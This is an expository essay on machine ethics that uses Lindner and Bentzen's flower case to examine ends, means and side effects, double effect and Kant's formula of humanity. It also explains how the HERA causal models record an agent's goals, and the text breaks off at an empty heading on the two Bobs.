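# Ends, means and side effects in machine ethics: is an agent responsible for a good outcome it brings about only as a means?

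## The flower case and the terms needed to judge it

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy, try to write moral principles precisely enough for a program to judge an act by them. Some of those principles depend on what the agent was trying to achieve. Philosophers have argued about the role of intention since at least the thirteenth century, when Thomas Aquinas held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided he does not intend the death. Most of the argument since then has concerned harm, but an example from 2018 concerns an act that harms nobody.

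Lindner and Bentzen (2018) present the flower case in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. Bob gives Alice flowers. Alice is thrilled, and seeing this makes Celia happy. Bob's goal is Celia's happiness and does not include Alice's. Lindner and Bentzen do not mention whether Bob likes Alice or what she believes about the gift.

They conclude that Bob acts immorally. He uses Alice to please Celia and does not include Alice in his goal, which is enough to make the act impermissible on their version of Kant's ethics, even though everyone ends up better off. They claim no earlier formalized principle could reach this verdict. A utilitarian, who judges an act by the total good it produces, would permit the gift, and they argue that the principle of double effect, which concerns harmful side effects, would permit it too. If Bob also wants Alice to be happy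 for her own sake, the gift becomes permissible.

### Ends, means and side effects

Bob's gift makes Alice happy, and her happiness makes Celia happy, which is what Bob wants. If the flowers did not please Alice, Celia would have nothing to be glad about and Bob's plan would fail.

An *end*, or goal, is an outcome the agent acts to bring about for its own sake within the plan being judged. In the story as told, Bob's plan stops at Celia's happiness, so her happiness is the end. But plans can usually be extended. If Bob wanted Celia in a good mood so that she would lend him her car, her happiness would be a step in the plan and getting the car would be the end. Anyone judging Bob therefore has to settle which plan is in question before classifying its outcomes.

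A *means* is an action or outcome through which the agent's plan brings about the end. Giving the flowers is a means, and so is Alice's happiness, although people tend to think of means as tools or deeds.

A *side effect* is an outcome that the agent foresees but that is neither the end nor a means to it. The original story has no clear example, so suppose that Bob bought the flowers from a florist and knew that she would make a small profit on them. The profit is good and Bob helped to cause it, but his plan would have worked just as well if she had sold the flowers at cost.

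It is tempting to put Alice's happiness in the same box as the florist's profit, since Bob seeks neither for its own sake. The difference appears in what he has reason to do. He has reason to find out which flowers Alice likes, and to try something else if she seems unmoved. He has no reason to do anything about the florist's margins. (He does use the florist, of course: her handing over the flowers is a means. One can use a person while her benefit remains a side effect.)

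Alice's happiness is then an *instrumental good*, meaning a good outcome that the agent brings about only as a means. The word "only" excludes the case of the kinder Bob, who wants to please both women, because for him Alice's happiness is both an end and a means to Celia's.

### What "responsible" can mean

Is Bob responsible for Alice's happiness? The question runs together at least three others, and they do not all have the same answer.

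He caused Alice's happiness, because without the gift, as things stood, she would not have had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates this kind of causal responsibility from moral responsibility. The flower case shows why one should, since the florist and the weather that let the flowers grow were also causes of her happiness.

Bob also brought about Alice's happiness intentionally, because an agent intends the means he chooses as well as the end. This is easy to miss, since "he didn't do it for her" sounds close to "he didn't mean to do it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which someone shoves a soldier onto a live grenade to shield the others nearby. He intends the harm to the soldier as a means to saving the others, even if he doesn't want it for its own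 sake. Bob intends Alice's happiness in the same way, whereas he merely foresees the florist's profit.

*Credit* here means the praise an agent deserves for a good outcome. Nothing said so far settles whether Bob deserves any. People often hold someone responsible by praising or blaming them, but the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on responsibility allows that someone can be morally responsible for conduct that earns neither. Bob's gift might be an example, or it might earn him reduced praise. Theories of praise differ on how to determine the amount.

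*Permissibility* concerns whether an act or plan may be done, which is separate from what doing it shows about the agent. Gibbard gives an example in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of T. M. Scanlon's book *Moral Dimensions*. A tyrant spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. He was morally required to spare the man, and nobody would tell him that he should have gone ahead with the torture because his motive for stopping was poor. Still, few people would admire him for it. Scanlon distinguishes the permissibility of an act from the meaning of the way someone does it, and the tyrant's fault belongs with the meaning.

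If we treat Bob like the tyrant, his gift of flowers is permissible, and if anything is wrong, it is how he thinks about Alice. This reading competes with Lindner and Bentzen's. Which one is right depends on whether an agent's purpose can affect permissibility at all, and philosophers disagree about that even when the stakes are far higher. Moschella reports that the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff compares cases that differ only in the agent's intent and finds no difference in what the agents may do.

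### Two principles about using means

Immanuel Kant's *formula of humanity*, from 1785, is a command to treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". It allows people to be used as means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, a passenger may use a taxi driver for transport much as a rider uses a horse, but must behave in a way the driver could agree to, for instance by paying the agreed price. To use a person *merely as a means* is to use her without at the same time treating her as an end.

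On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, an agent uses another person if he intentionally does something to her or with her for the sake of his end and intends her presence or participation to contribute to it. Bob uses Alice in this sense, because he gives her the flowers and relies on her reaction. The same entry describes a runner who enjoys the singing of a stranger walking by and benefits from the stranger without using him. Celia is in the runner's position, because she enjoys something that Alice's reaction happens to provide. Whether Bob uses Alice merely as a means is a harder question, and Lindner and Bentzen's verdict depends on the answer.

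The word "end" has two senses here. Kant's formula applies it to people, while an end in a plan is an outcome the agent tries to bring about. For Kant, humanity is primarily an end in the sense of a limit, something one must not act against while pursuing other things. Lindner and Bentzen connect the two senses by stipulating that an agent treats a person as an end when some goal of the action affects her positively and none affects her negatively. Kant's formula can be read in other ways. They call their work a "rational reconstruction" and do not claim to have the correct interpretation of Kant, so an objection to their verdict on Bob need not be an objection to Kant.

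The *principle of double effect* holds that a harm may be permissible as a side effect of pursuing a good when it would be wrong as a means to that good. The standard illustration has two bombers. The factory bomber attacks a munitions factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The terror bomber attacks civilians because their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. Suppose that both kill the same number of people and are equally certain in advance that they will. Defenders of the principle hold that the factory bomber may be acting permissibly and the terror bomber is not. The terror bomber's plan needs the deaths, whereas the factory bomber would still achieve his aim if the civilians somehow all survived. Foreseeing a harm without intending it is never a sufficient excuse, however. Among other conditions, the good must be in proportion to the harm, and on plausible versions of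 the principle the agent must try to keep the harm small. In *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, Dumitrescu (2019) challenges the claim, which he finds in Elizabeth Anscombe's philosophy of war, that such a bomber only foresees the deaths.

### Why good effects raise a different problem

Writers on means and side effects have concentrated on harm because people who cause it may need to know whether an exception to a prohibition applies. A surgeon, a soldier or someone fighting off an attacker, for example, may do things that would ordinarily be forbidden. The doctrine of double effect developed in Catholic moral theology, and its familiar applications all look like exceptions to the general prohibition on causing a human death. No such prohibition covers making Alice happy, so Bob doesn't need an exception.

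The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect points out that if a patient and her doctor both regard a hastened death as good for her, even a secular version of the principle does not apply, because the effect is a benefit rather than a harm. The same goes for the flowers. Lindner and Bentzen are right that a follower of double effect would permit Bob's act, but this permission reflects the absence of any harm to assess, not a considered judgment in favour of using Alice.

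One also cannot simply reverse the principle for good effects. Its defenders hold that a harm chosen as a means is harder to justify than the same harm as a side effect, but there is no equally clear ranking for benefits. In one respect Bob deserves more credit for Alice's happiness than for the florist's profit, because he aimed at it and took trouble over it. But Alice may also have a complaint that the florist lacks, because Bob used her delight as an instrument and would have had no use for it if Celia had been out of the room. Her happiness being a means therefore seems to count both for and against Bob, and double effect does not explain how to weigh the two. Kant's formula is at least relevant to the complaint, since a person can use somebody wrongly without leaving her worse off.

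### Why a machine needs the purpose written down

Researchers in machine ethics had formalized several principles before Lindner and Bentzen turned to Kant's formula, including utilitarianism, double effect and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Lindner and Bentzen want their interpretation to be explicit enough to determine whether a specific action is permissible in a specific situation. They implemented it in HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a software library meant for machines such as care robots, robotic tutors and self-driving cars.

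Such a program needs little information to apply some principles. For utilitarianism, it needs the available actions, their consequences and a value for each consequence. It does not need information about what anyone was trying to do.

Applying Kant's formula takes more than a complete description of what caused what. The original Bob and the kinder Bob buy the same flowers and hand them over with the same words, and Alice and Celia react identically, so the causal description is the same in both cases. Yet Lindner and Bentzen forbid the original Bob's gift and permit the kinder Bob's. A program that reproduces their verdicts must therefore receive the purpose as a separate piece of information. They supply it by attaching to each action a *goal set*, the list of outcomes that the model marks as the agent's ends. Double effect creates the same need, because the two bombers may cause equal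 destruction.

A human judge fills this gap without noticing, using what she knows of Bob and how he glances at Celia. The program relies on what someone has entered. This makes the assumption visible, and anyone who thinks better of Bob can change the entry and see whether the verdict changes. But a false entry gives a false verdict without warning. The modeller's judgment also affects more than the goal set. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects that Lindner and Bentzen base moral evaluation on an informal and subjective notion of how people are affected.

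### The order in which to judge a plan

Someone judging Bob's plan, whether by hand or with a program, can take the questions in this order.

1. Sort the outcomes Bob foresaw into ends, means and side effects. It is best to do this before forming a moral opinion of him, because Joshua Knobe's research suggests that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.
2. Write down what causes what, whom each outcome helps or harms, and which outcomes belong in the goal set.
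3. Test whether the act is permissible, and name the principle used, since a Kantian and a utilitarian can disagree about the same flowers. If the plan has several actions, test the earlier ones too.
4. Check the stated goal against the evidence. Suppose Bob claims that he wanted to please Alice, but he only ever brings her flowers when Celia is visiting. Then the goal set is probably wrong, and the judge has to go back to the sorting.
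5. Decide what credit Bob deserves. This comes last because it depends on his real goal, and because a verdict that he was allowed to give the flowers leaves it open.

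## How to tell an end, a means and a side effect apart

Lindner and Bentzen stipulate what Bob wants, so the effects of his gift are easy to sort into ends, means and side effects. Outside the story, a judge would have to work out what he wants. Philosophers of action have proposed several tests, but each fails in some cases, so using more than one helps. A sensible order is to ask Bob for his reasons, then look at how he plans and how he reacts when something goes wrong, and then ask what he would have done had things been different.

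### Asking Bob why

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines an intentional action as one to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because something startled him can also answer a "why?" question, but his answer gives only a cause, which Anscombe distinguishes from a reason. The question does not apply if the agent did not know he was doing the thing, but it still applies if he says he did it for no particular reason.

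Her main example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm up and down to pump, pumps to fill the house's water supply, and fills it to poison the people inside. Each time we ask why, the answer describes more of what he is doing and gives an intention with which he does the things already mentioned. Whether he does something intentionally depends on how it is described. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father.

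Bob buys the flowers to give them to Alice, he gives them to her to please her, and he wants to please her because Celia will be happy to see it. If someone then asks what he wants Celia's happiness for, Bob may find the question odd. Anscombe's explanation is that a series of "What for?" questions can continue only until the agent says what is desirable about the thing he wants. Bob's last answer gives his end, and the outcomes he named before it are means. The kinder Bob gives two answers when asked why he wants to please Alice. He mentions Celia, but he also says that it is good for Alice to be happy, and that second answer needs no further reason.

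The florist's profit does not appear anywhere in the chain. Bob cannot say he was unaware of it. If someone asks why he is enriching the florist, though, he will reply that he wasn't trying to, and that flowers cost what they cost. Anscombe considers a pumper who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His reply gives no reason for poisoning anybody, so it falls outside the range of answers that mark an action as intentional. (He may still be a monster. The test is about what he intends.)

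Bob might also answer that he is doing it out of friendship for Celia. Friendship is a motive, which Anscombe treats as a wider notion than an intention. Citing friendship offers a way to interpret the gift, and citing revenge or gratitude would refer to something that has already happened, but none of these is an outcome that Bob is trying to produce. A judge who recorded "friendship" as Bob's end would be mistaking a motive for an end.

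Anscombe adds a check on any claim of the form "he does this in order that that should happen". If the agent is told that the result won't happen, he must accept that, if this is true, he can't act with that intention. Suppose a friend tells Bob that Alice hates lilies. If Bob believes her, he can still give Alice the lilies, but he can no longer claim that he is doing it to please her. If the friend tells him instead that the florist makes no profit on lilies, he can go ahead with the same intention.

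All of this relies on Bob's own answers. Anscombe asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. Her example of the pumper gives a reason for doubt, since a hired poisoner could also say he was only doing his job.

### How Bob plans

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explains intention through the way people plan. He makes the example of the two bombers more specific in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. The terror bomber now targets a school. The factory bomber, whom Bratman calls Strategic Bomber, knows that bombing the munitions plant will also destroy a school next door. He has worried a good deal about the children and has concluded that destroying the plant is important enough to outweigh their deaths. On the commonsense view he still does not intend their deaths, so intending a result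 cannot be the same as having it vividly in mind.

Bratman says his main interest is the psychology, not the moral principle, which makes the pair of cases a useful test for theories of intention. A theory that implies that both men intend the deaths, or that neither does, misses a distinction that most people think they can see.

*The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) sets out three marks of intention that the moral philosopher Frances Kamm takes from Bratman. A person who intends a result looks for means to it, tries another way if one fails, and rules out other intentions that conflict with it. If the school is about to close for a holiday, the terror bomber has to bring the raid forward or find another school. He also has to turn down any proposal to warn the families. The factory bomber can welcome the holiday, and he can agree to the warning as long as it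 doesn't put the raid at risk.

Bob shows all three marks with respect to Alice's happiness. He wants to know which flowers she likes, which is the first mark, and he is ready to try a second bouquet if the first leaves her unmoved, which is the second. The third is that if he had been planning to tell Alice that evening that he had scratched her car, he has to put it off, because the news would spoil her happiness. The florist's profit doesn't limit his plans in this way, and he could haggle with the florist over the price without interfering with anything he intends.

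The flower case is in one way a cleaner test than the bomber case, because the original Bob and the kinder Bob differ only in what they want. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, complains that philosophers have left the bomber example underdescribed. If the two bombers' circumstances differ, the moral difference between them may come from those circumstances and not from what each intends. Bratman's pilots do aim at different buildings.

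Failing Bratman's test, at least in Kamm's version, is weaker evidence than passing it. Liao describes a party guest whose mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray, not knowing that it contains nuts. The guest notices that the nuts would kill the man, who is allergic to them, and passes the tray. He did not search for a way to kill his enemy, and we can add that he would not try again if the man decided he wasn't hungry. Liao thinks he clearly intends the death all the same. A lazy Bob would resemble this guest. He happens to be carrying flowers when he runs into Alice and Celia, sees what would happen if he handed the flowers over, and does so, though he wouldn't have crossed the road to buy them and won't bother with a second bunch. Alice's happiness is still his means. So if Bob does bring a second bouquet, that is good evidence that he intended to please her, but not bringing one is only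 weak evidence that he didn't.

### Would he have acted without it?

There is a quicker test, and most people reach for it first. Would Bob still have given the flowers if he had expected a particular effect to be missing? In the form Liao discusses, if someone declines to act because the act would not bring about an effect, then he intended that effect. (This resembles the but-for test for causes, but it concerns the agent's decision, whereas the but-for test concerns what would have happened without an event.)

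By this test, Bob intends Alice's happiness, because he would not buy the flowers if they did not make her happy, but he does not intend the florist's profit. The test can also separate ends from means if we remove whatever the effect is supposed to lead to. Suppose Celia is already as happy as she can be. The original Bob then has no reason to give Alice the flowers, but the kinder Bob still does.

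The counterfactual test can mislead, as Kamm's party example shows. You want to give a party in order to have fun. It will leave a mess, and you would not hold it if you had to clear up alone, but you expect your friends to feel indebted and help. You would cancel the party if you thought they would not feel indebted, so by the test you intend their indebtedness. Kamm thinks this is wrong. You give the party *because* they will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel that way. Your aim is to have fun, and their indebtedness removes the mess as an objection.

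Similarly, suppose Bob thinks it shabby to buy from a florist who is selling at a loss, and would walk out if he learned that she was. He would not buy the flowers unless she made money on them, so her profit makes a difference to his decision. But he is not trying to make money for her, and her profit does nothing to please Alice or Celia. It only removes his objection to buying, so on the definitions used here it is still a side effect. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect, Lawrence Masek distinguishes side effects that motivate an agent from those that do not. If Bob gave the florist extra money to make sure she made a profit, the case would change, because he would then be doing something for the sake of her profit.

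Kamm bases the *doctrine of triple effect* on this distinction. The doctrine adds a third kind of effect to those an agent intends and those he merely foresees. The agent acts because of effects of this third kind, but does not intend them. Pruss (2020), in *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect*, gives a version in which the third effect is good. A foreseen evil leads to a benefit, and the agent counts the benefit among his reasons for acting, though he does not intend it.

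She wanted the distinction for a harder case. In the ordinary trolley case, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may turn it. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the tram would kill them from the other direction if it did not hit the one person and stop. Turning the tram therefore saves the five only if it hits him. By the counterfactual test, whoever turns the tram intends to hit the man, so double effect would forbid it. Thomson thought turning the tram was permissible, since an extra bit of track could hardly matter, and she concluded that philosophers should give up double effect.

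Kamm tries to defend turning the tram as permissible by using Bratman's marks of intention to argue that the person who turns it does not intend to hit the man on the track. This person does not look for ways of hitting him, and need not be willing to give the tram an extra push if it were going to jump over him. The same person could consistently turn the tram and then run to pull him clear. On Kamm's account, this person's goal is to deal with the threat from the front. Turning the tram creates a new threat from behind, which the man's body happens to stop, just as the guests clean up the mess.

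Liao finds this hard to believe. Someone who rescues five people from a tram does not particularly care which side it comes from. Her end is to keep it from hitting them, and hitting the one man is her means. The verdict Kamm set out to explain is also open to doubt. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, reports an online survey in which about 90 per cent of respondents accepted turning the tram in the ordinary case, but only about half did when the track looped.

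It seems that Bob could not use Kamm's distinction to say that he gave the flowers because Alice would be happy, and not in order to make her happy. In the party case, one can describe the fun and explain why it is fun without mentioning anybody's sense of debt. Alice's happiness, by contrast, is what pleases Celia, and it does not remove an obstacle to Bob's goal. Bob would also happily buy more flowers, which is the equivalent of the extra push.

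Even if a person can show that he did not act in order to produce an effect, this might not excuse him much, because he may still have treated somebody as a convenience. Liao imagines someone who invites a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because he enjoys the friend's company, but who would not have suggested it without expecting the friend to insist on paying. He does not arrange the dinner in order to get a free meal, yet he still seems to be taking advantage of his friend.

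### Does Alice have to be happy, or only look happy?

Celia is happy because she can see from Alice's face that Alice is pleased. If Alice hated the flowers but hid it well, Celia would be just as happy and Bob's plan would still succeed. So Bob could say that he intended only for Alice to look happy, and that her actual happiness was a side effect, like the florist's profit.

Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*, and it is a serious difficulty for double effect. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls the idea behind this the narrow conception of an intended means, on which an agent intends only what he believes to be minimally necessary for his end, under the description that makes it necessary. Hardly any plan strictly requires a death,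 so on this conception agents could describe their means finely enough to deny intending almost any killing, and the principle would forbid almost nothing.

A case in Pruss's *Plans and their Accomplishment* shows how absurd this can get. A man follows a magnate's instructions to sneak into a zoo at night and shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. At his trial, he says that he intended to kill a mammal and that it did not matter to him that this one was human.

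The usual reply is that some effects are so close to what the agent strictly intends that they count as intended too. Philippa Foot gave a classic example, which *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes at length. A fat man is stuck in the exit of a cave, water is rising, and the explorers trapped behind him use dynamite to get out. It would be ridiculous for them to say that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. Foot also saw the difficulty with this reply, which is that nobody had said how close an effect must be to count as intended.

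One could try to do without closeness by saying that the terror bomber kills the civilians as a means of making them seem dead. McMahan doubts that proponents of double effect can accept this. Many of them share Aquinas's view of self-defence, which permits killing an attacker because the defender intends only to stop him. McMahan imagines someone whose only defence is a flame-thrower at close range. If the bomber kills in order to make the civilians seem dead, then it looks as if this person kills in order to incapacitate the attacker, and Aquinas's reason for permitting the killing no longer applies.

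For Bob, though, this reply seems right. He plans to get the smile by pleasing Alice, so pleasing her is his means, even if he could perhaps have paid her to act instead, just as he could have used chocolates instead of flowers. Masek (2010), in *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect*, defines an intended effect as one that is the agent's end, or that he believes belongs to the causal sequence that will result in his end. Bob believes that the flowers will make Alice happy, that her happiness will show, and that Celia will see it. Alice's happiness comes before the smile in that sequence, so by this definition Bob intends her happiness, even though a false smile would have done.

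A small change to the story makes Alice's happiness a side effect instead of a means. Suppose Alice is so polite that she beams at any gift the moment she receives it, and only begins to enjoy the flowers later, when she is alone. Bob knows this. Celia sees the polite smile, so Bob's plan is complete before Alice feels any happiness. The flowers, the smile and the happiness are all still there, but whether her happiness is a means depends on how Bob expects to reach his end. He may never have thought about that in so much detail.

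No definition has settled the wider dispute. Stuchlik (2021), who defends double effect, concedes in *The Closeness Problem* that a criterion of closeness is extremely hard to specify. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports no clear resolution.

### Quinn's repair

In 1989 Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and whether that involvement harms them, rather than whether he intends the harm itself. Quinn calls such cases *direct agency*. He holds that they take more to justify than equally harmful *indirect agency*, where the agent intends no such involvement or the involvement does not contribute to the harm. A terror bomber's act is direct agency even if he intends his victims only to seem dead, because he intends his bombs to strike them and they die as a result.

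The proposal is appealing in Bob's case because we no longer have to choose between the smile and the happiness. Bob deliberately involves Alice in a scene for Celia's benefit, and her part in it serves his purpose whichever of the two he strictly intends. But if we adapt Quinn's definition to benefits, it also covers the florist, because Bob deliberately involves her in a sale, her part in it serves his purpose, and she gains from it. Quinn's distinction is about how the agent involves people, so it cannot separate someone whose benefit is a means from someone who is useful to the plan and happens to benefit.

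Fischer and his co-authors found the same kind of looseness with harms. In their example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but he would feel awkward with Sam there, so he gets Sam to leave by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area, and Sam is killed on the way, as Jack foresaw. Jack's act is dreadful, but Sam's death does nothing to help him, since he only needs Sam to leave. His case therefore resembles the factory bomber's in structure. Yet Quinn's definition groups him with the terror bomber, because he deliberately involved Sam in leaving the library to further his purpose, and Sam died as a result.

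Quinn could tighten the definition by requiring the harm to come from the same aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent's purpose. Jack's agency would now be indirect, because Sam's absence served Jack's purpose but the drive killed Sam. But the terror bomber could then use the same excuse, because the seeming deaths served his purpose and the real ones were incidental in the same sense. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still has to answer how close the harm must be to what the agent intends. That seems fair, at least for the two readings of the definition that they consider.

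Quinn also limits his principle to acts that would violate somebody's right whatever the agent intended. Otherwise it would count against summoning a person for jury duty. McMahan objects with the case of a nephew who asks his wealthy uncle to run out in a storm and roll up the car windows. The nephew does nothing wrong if he wants the windows closed and ignores a one-in-a-million risk of lightning. McMahan thinks the intention transforms the act if the nephew instead hopes that lightning will kill his uncle so that he can inherit. But the request violates no right in either case, so Quinn's principle does not apply. It does not apply to Bob giving Alice flowers either, so anyone who thinks Bob does wrong needs an account on which intention can matter even when the act would not otherwise violate a right.

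### When the close effect is a good one

Being happy differs from looking happy in the same way that being dead differs from looking dead, but when the effect is good, a different person has a reason to exploit the difference. The terror bomber wants to say that he intended people only to look dead, because he can then deny that he intended their deaths. Bob would rather say that he wanted Alice to be happy, which is true, since he wanted it as a means. It is Bob's critic who has a reason to draw the finer distinction and say that Bob cared only about whether Alice looked happy.

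Less also depends on the answer when the effect is good. Reclassifying a death from a means to a side effect can make a forbidden act permissible, but Bob needs no such exception, and Alice's happiness was not his end on either description. The description still affects what Bob can take credit for. If he planned to please her, he at least succeeded in something he set out to do for her, whatever his reason, but if he planned only on the polite smile, her later enjoyment of the flowers is closer to luck.

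Counting effects as intended because they are close to what the agent intended also causes a different problem when the effects are good. This policy is cautious for harms, since it makes excuses harder to find, but for benefits it gives the agent too much credit. Suppose Alice sleeps better that night because the flowers cheered her up. Her sleeping better is very close to her being happy, so a loose rule would count it as something Bob intended, even though it never crossed his mind.

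Anyone who writes Bob's case into a formal model has to decide whether Celia's happiness depends on Alice being happy or only on Alice looking happy. If it depends only on Alice looking happy, Alice's happiness is no longer one of Bob's means. In conversation we can usually leave this vague, because the easiest way to make someone look happy is to make her happy.

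## How a causal model records the agent's purpose

Lindner and Bentzen settle the question of Alice's smile simply by making Celia's happiness depend on Alice's in their model. They model causes using a method from the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern. Such a model can show that the gift pleases both women, but it cannot record which of them Bob had in mind. Bentzen, Lindner and their colleague Bernhard Nebel added a record of the agent's purpose in stages between 2016 and 2018, and changed what it contained along the way.

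### Variables, equations and interventions

Lindner and Bentzen introduce their models with someone who presses a light switch in order to read. Every event or circumstance becomes a variable that is either true or false. Pressing the switch is an action variable. The bulb's being broken is a background variable, a circumstance that holds or fails whatever the agent does. The light's being on and the agent's being able to read are consequence variables, and each has an equation that fixes its value:

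```
lightOn     := press and not bulbBroken
canReadBook := lightOn
```

The modeller chooses the values of the action and background variables, and the equations determine the rest. Consequences that depend only on actions and background come first, then consequences that depend on those, and so on. This works only if no variable depends on itself through a loop, so the definition excludes loops.

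To find causes we also need *interventions*, which set a variable to true or false, overriding its equation and leaving the other equations alone. An event is a *but-for cause* of a result if both are true in the situation and an intervention that makes the event false also makes the result false. Pressing the switch is a but-for cause of being able to read. As Lindner and Bentzen point out, so is the bulb being intact, because the person can't read if an intervention breaks it.

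Under the equations for Bob's case, Alice is happy if he gives her the flowers, and Celia is happy if Alice is. Suppose we intervene to make Alice's happiness false. Bob still gives her the flowers, because an intervention does not change earlier events, but Celia is no longer happy. Alice's happiness is therefore a but-for cause of Celia's. Celia's happiness is not a but-for cause of Alice's, because intervening on it does not change whether Alice is happy.

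### Intentions as sets of consequences

Bentzen put intentions into a model of this kind in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016). His case came from an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues, who built a robot that rescues other robots standing in for people. According to the slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course, the rescuer moves in front of someone heading for danger, which causes a little discomfort but makes the person turn away. When two of these stand-ins were equally far away, the robot could dither between them and save neither, as in a run shown in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot*.

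The rescue has a good effect and a slightly bad one, so double effect is a natural principle to try. Bentzen's model contains actions, causes, intentions and *utilities*, which are numbers for how good or bad something is. The principle permits an act exactly when a certain formula is true. Bentzen represents intentions as sets of consequences, as he explains in a conference abstract from the same year, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (Bentzen, 2016). An unintended side effect is then easy to express as a consequence that the action causes but that is not in the set.

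*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes software built on these models. Each action has its own intention set. The set must contain the action itself, it can't contain both an outcome and its opposite, and the action must causally influence every consequence in it. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney) explains why the set includes the action. Someone who pulls a lever to save a person intends the rescue, but she also intends the pulling, because it is voluntary.

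The rules don't specify whether intention sets also include means, but in the main example that bears on this, they do not. A care robot wants the elderly Mr Smith to exercise, so it tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes the lie, which motivates him to exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy. The robot's intention set contains only the lie and his health. Lindner and colleagues describe his health as the only consequence the robot intends, although its plan would fail if he did not believe the lie.

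Philosophers would normally count the false belief as intended, since it is the robot's means. An intention set of this kind is closer to a list of ends, with the action added. The examples tend to follow this pattern, but it is not a requirement. In *Formal Ethics for Social Robots*, Bentzen (2017) describes a case in which somebody stops a hacked self-driving vehicle by pushing a small car, and four people survive. The intention set contains the push, the vehicle's stopping and the four survivals. It therefore includes a means, since stopping the vehicle is a step towards saving the four. It omits the smashing of the small car, which is also a means, and a harmful one.

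Leaving out a harmful means matters less than it might seem, because the 2017 version of double effect has a separate test for harmful means. The principle permits an act that meets five conditions.

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. The agent intends something good.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The consequences that the act causes are good on balance.

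The robot's lie passes the second condition, since the false belief is not in the intention set. But it fails the fourth, because Mr Smith would not have become healthy without that belief. The fourth condition does not use the intention set, so a program can find the harmful means from the equations whether or not the modeller has listed it there.

We can apply the same five conditions to Bob's gift, though Lindner and colleagues do not. Let each woman's happiness have a utility of 1, and let Bob's intention set contain the gift and Celia's happiness. The gift meets every condition. It still does if we add Alice's happiness to the set to represent the kinder Bob. So recording the agent's purpose in the model is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The ethical principle must also take that purpose into account when the effects are good, and double effect requires only that the agent intend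 at least one good thing.

The 2017 model also doesn't represent persons. It can assign Alice's happiness a utility of 1, which records that something good happens but not that it happens to Alice. Lindner and colleagues name this as a limitation, because some principles depend on whether the person an act harms also gains from it.

### Persons, effects and goals

The Kantian model of 2018 drops the utilities and adds a list of *moral patients*, the people whom the agent has to consider, including the agent. It also records who gains or loses from each action or consequence. Each entry names the action or consequence, the person, and a plus or minus sign, so (alice_happy, Alice, +) means that Alice's happiness is good for Alice. The signs don't show how much a person gains or loses, so a bunch of flowers gets the same plus as a rescue from drowning. Each action also has a goal set, which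 replaces the intention set.

Lindner and Bentzen define three things with this apparatus.

- An action *treats a person as an end* if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none of its goals affects her negatively.
- On *Reading 1*, an action *treats a person as a means* if it causes some event that affects her, for better or worse, and that event is a but-for cause of one of the goals. The event can be the action itself.
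- On *Reading 2*, an action treats a person as a means if it causes any event that affects her, whether or not the event contributes to a goal.

The rule is that an action is permissible if and only if it treats as an end everyone it treats as a means. In symbols, the rule requires Means(*p*) → End(*p*) for every person *p*. Either reading of "means" can be used.

The word "direct" in Reading 2 is misleading, because in the paper a direct consequence is anything the action is a but-for cause of, however many steps away. Celia's happiness counts as direct even though it comes two steps after the gift. Anyone who is a means on Reading 1 is also a means on Reading 2. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is probably closer to what people ordinarily mean, and Reading 2 is closer to what some expect of Kantian ethics. They leave the choice to the modeller.

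In the ordinary trolley case, the verdict depends on which reading is used. The goal of pulling the lever is the five people's survival. The death of the man on the side track does not contribute to that goal, so on Reading 1 the act does not treat him as a means, and Lindner and Bentzen permit it. On Reading 2 he is treated as a means because pulling the lever causes his death, and the act is impermissible because no goal benefits him.

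They also hold that an action is wrong if one of its goals harms somebody. This follows from the rule, though indirectly. Every event is a but-for cause of itself, since making it false makes it false. If a goal harms Alice, then the goal is an event that affects her and causes a goal, so the action treats her as a means on Reading 1. It does not treat her as an end, because a goal harms her. By the same reasoning, Celia's happiness is a but-for cause of itself, so Bob's gift strictly speaking treats her as a means to it. That sounds wrong in English, but it does not make the gift wrong, because the gift also treats her as an end.

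### The two Bobs in the model

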